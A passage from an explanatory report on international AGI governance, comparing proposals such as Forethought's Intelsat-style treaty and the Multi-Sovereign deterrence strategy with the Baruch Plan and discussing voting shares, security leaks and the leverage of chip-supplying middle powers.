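Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the Intelsat model into a draft treaty. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six founders. The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies would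 otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, which Forethought accepts in exchange for more control over when to stop.

The two-thirds rule might restrain the United States less than it seems. Companies could buy shares but could not vote. If they bought all 23% of the shares on offer to newcomers, and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold at least 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5% of the votes. Only the need for five other founders' consent would then limit it.

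The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy of 2026 combines a shared project with the threat of sabotage that MAIM relies on. An International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most of the chips used for advanced AI at a few remote sites and supervise AI development there. Its model is the European Coal and Steel Community, which put French and West German heavy industry under a common authority in 1952. Around 30% of the members, acting together, could switch off the chips, and in extreme cases a single state could attack the sites. The low threshold would make it hard for a majority to protect a dangerous project, but it would also let a minority with a secret project halt everyone else's.

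| | MAGIC | CERN for AI | Intelsat for AGI | Multi-Sovereign strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any state that signs | European states and partners such as Canada | Nine founders, with others free to buy in | Any willing state, ideally every AI power |
| Voting | No rule specified | Member states have final control | 52% for the United States, with two-thirds needed for major decisions | Strong executive, with a shutdown power for about 30% of members |
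| Compute | One site in a neutral country | Europe | Half in the United States, half in other founding states | A few remote sites |
| Access to results | All members share the benefits, but few see the research | Partnerships and licences, with limits on sensitive technology | Members share profits, and approved outsiders can buy access | Members use the AI for approved, monitored purposes |
| Outside projects | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed | Need approval above 10²⁷ FLOP | Banned above a limit that falls as algorithms improve |

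MAGIC and Forethought's Intelsat for AGI would both limit the size of training runs outside the joint project, but their limits differ by a factor of a thousand. Every publicly recorded training run, including GPT-6 Astra's, would fall under Forethought's limit, though the project's members could lower it later.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. It would begin with a pilot project, expand if the pilot succeeded, absorb the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Access to advanced chips would be a main reason to join. Starting with allies is politically easier, but China would see the alliance grow stronger before anyone offered China an agreement.

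The allies would add little computing power. By the rough figures in earlier sections, the United States has about seven times as much as China. Adding every other country's chips would raise that to nine times at most. The allies matter more for the machines and parts they supply.

### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a committee under the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run all dangerous nuclear plants. Any such plant outside the authority would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to guess what a government intended. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no state would gain too much if the system collapsed.

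President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch made it tougher. In his speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. He estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, too soon for long debates. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system was working.

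Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect, then arrange supervision afterwards. Each state would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain.

The two sides argued over sequence because either order would leave one of them exposed in the meantime. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of uranium supplies, including those of the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a hidden American veto, because the United States would learn Soviet secrets and could still withdraw and keep its bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. The Security Council veto caused a bigger public quarrel but probably mattered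 less, because if a great power broke the agreement, the others could stop it only by threatening war, whatever the voting rules were.

According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither side showed any sign of changing its position over the next six months. Stalin's papers suggest slightly more movement. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reports that in November he approved a proposal for permanent inspections within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. But in August 1945 he had started a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. At the end of December the UN's atomic commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from taking effect.

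Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan had more than enough reasons to fail. American leaders expected to keep their monopoly for years, so they saw little need for concessions. Stalin wanted his own bomb, and inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have revealed more about the Soviet Union than he could tolerate. Better diplomacy would probably not have changed the result.

### Would the same problems return?

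A joint project would bring back almost the same dispute over who moves first. Either the United States would have to put its chips and best models under joint control before it could be sure that China had no secret project, or China would have to open its laboratories first. Small, equal steps would help, but they are hard to design when one side has so much more computing power. The White House also already rejects global control of AI, and it has less reason to compromise while it expects to stay ahead.

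In some ways conditions are better now than in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. The best Chinese models are only months behind American ones, and Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that a bargain might have been easier to find in 1946 if the superpowers had been more equal. There is also no public sign that either government has ordered a crash programme like Stalin's.

Other differences make agreement harder. Hiroshima had shown everyone what an atomic bomb could do, while the worst dangers of AI are still predictions. Governments controlled nuclear technology, but companies own most advanced AI. Zaidi and Dafoe add that extra nuclear weapons bring little benefit once a state can reliably retaliate, whereas the benefits of more advanced AI have no obvious limit. Members of an AI project might therefore always see something to gain by breaking away.

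One failed negotiation doesn't show that every later one would fail. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a much weaker body, followed in 1957. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly.

### A rival left outside

China could see an alliance of democracies as a hostile bloc, and some of the alliance's supporters have given it reason to. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei's call for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". They warn that such aims could provoke a limited attack on the alliance's data centres.

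Forethought proposes to reward outsiders for staying out of the race. Countries that did not train models above the limit without permission would get a share of the profits and could buy access to some models. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. China could join the project, and Forethought leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make that easier.

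But China would have little power as a member. Together, the nine founders would have 67% of the votes, so they could outvote China on every question even if it bought all the shares on offer. Staying outside would be no safer, because nobody could force an alliance that had AGI to keep its promise about sovereignty. China would have much better reason to join if it were a founder with the power to block decisions, but Forethought assumes that the US would refuse this.

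### Could a member take the results and leave?

Members could use what they learned from the project to build AGI on their own. Britain did this with the atomic bomb. It joined the Manhattan Project as a junior partner, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that cut off nuclear secrets even to allies. Britain then used what its scientists had learned to help build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952.

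Forethought's proposal would encrypt the finished model and divide it among the founders, so that unlocking it would require two-thirds of them to agree. The leaders of every founding state could also shut down the data centres remotely. These measures are partly a defence against the United States, which might otherwise seize the half of the computers located on its territory.

A determined host could probably get round these safeguards. Chips have to decrypt a model to run it, so engineers on site might copy it at that point or disconnect the remote switch first. The safeguards also can't protect what researchers know. Hausenloy and colleagues would forbid staff to do similar work after they left, but a government that wanted their knowledge would be unlikely to enforce the ban.

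Each extra member also gives spies another way in. If each of nine founders had an independent 5% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 37%. A country with few chips could do little with the secrets it stole, though it could sell them to a country with more. The greatest danger comes from members that could finish building AGI on their own, and a project most needs those members if it is to end the race.

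### Who would control a monopoly?

A successful project would give its managers enormous power. Forethought considers this a drawback compared with well-regulated private companies, but thinks one government with sole control of AGI would be more dangerous. Its draft calls for rules against making the AI loyal to any one country or person. Forethought also expects governments that fear one another to insist on checks.

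Those checks would work only while the members could still act independently. Governments that relied on the same AI for defence, public services and economic growth might find it very hard to switch it off.

A monopoly could also make mistakes that competitors would have noticed. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative to a single site, though this would make security harder.

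*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes that companies continue to develop AGI under government rules, without a central project, while investors around the world buy shares in them. This would be much quicker to arrange than a new international laboratory, an advantage if AGI is close. But it would spread profits more widely than control, and owning shares in an American company would not protect China from the American government.

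### Can diplomats move faster than engineers?

States can found an international project in less time than a sprint would take (about three and a half years), but the quick examples all involve friendly states. Intelsat's members took about two years to reach their interim agreements. The Coal and Steel Community took about 27 months from the first French proposal in May 1950 to the opening of its institutions. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor whose members include the United States, Russia and China, took 21 years from the Soviet proposal in 1985 to the signing of the agreement in 2006. Belfield expects the institutions he proposes to take years or decades.

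Forethought proposes saving time by signing a temporary agreement first, as Intelsat did. Members would settle the lasting terms within five years of reaching AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. This approach worked well for Intelsat's weaker members. The final agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share of the votes at 40% and took the management away from an American company. But the United States still needed the other members' cooperation in 1973, and a state that controlled AGI might not need anyone's.

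Talks on a joint project could even speed up the race. If governments expected the project to divide votes according to strength, each would want to be as strong as possible before signing. They could reduce this incentive by agreeing early to base the votes on each state's strength at a past date.

### States that cannot afford a sprint

Most states could not sprint to artificial general intelligence, but the results would still affect them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines a middle power in AI as a place that has no frontier developer but can still influence how companies use their models there. Four of America's partners also have more direct power because they supply things that makers of advanced chips need.

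| Supplier | What it provides | What limits its leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's machines for printing the most advanced chips, which no other company sells | The machines contain American parts, and those already sold keep working |
| Japan | Specialised chemicals, silicon wafers and chipmaking tools | It depends on American military protection |
| South Korea | Most of the world's high-bandwidth memory | The American firm Micron makes this memory too |
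| Taiwan | Manufacture and packaging of most advanced AI chips | It relies on American support against China |

Forethought imagines such countries threatening to withhold supplies from an American project or sell them to China instead. They could also forbid their citizens to work on the project or close their markets to its products. Forethought admits that these threats look unlikely today but thinks governments would act differently if they believed AGI was near.

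By then it might be too late for an embargo, because the chips already installed in the United States would keep working. The suppliers have the most leverage years before AGI, when they are least likely to be worried enough to use it.

Other democracies would be harder to ignore if they acted together, and Forethought suggests that they form a coalition before negotiating with Washington. The Multi-Sovereign strategy goes further and would have France and Britain announce in advance which AI developments might lead them to intervene. Such a warning from two nuclear powers would get attention, but it could also frighten the United States into hiding its work.

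According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, the analyst Anton Leicht argues that middle powers' domestic rules never did much to restrain frontier developers and are now counterproductive. He also thinks that seeking national independence in AI could leave these countries on a "permanent periphery". His criticism applies better to countries that try to copy American companies than to the Netherlands or Taiwan, which are already strong at a stage of production that those companies cannot do without.

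The United Nations gives every state a voice but little power. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of a UN advisory body, as one of the most comprehensive attempts to assess how the world governs AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

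The panel could give countries that can't test advanced models themselves a shared account of the risks. But the panel and the dialogue are both restricted to non-military AI, and neither can impose limits. Forethought thinks a joint project led by the UN would be more legitimate than an alliance of democracies and more likely to include China. It would also be less feasible and more prone to deadlock in the Security Council, where both the United States and China have a veto.

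Smaller states can join a leader's project or press the leaders to accept limits. Joining would bring them AI services and some influence. In Forethought's design, the eight founders other than the United States would each have less than 2% of the votes on average, but any four of them could block a major decision. Limits would also protect countries outside the project, but only if Washington and Beijing agreed to them.

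Before they join, the chip suppliers may be able to set conditions, promising machines and memory only to a project that lets a minority of members order a pause and keeps a founder's seat open for China. Washington might refuse, but that would be harder while it still needed the suppliers' next few years of production.
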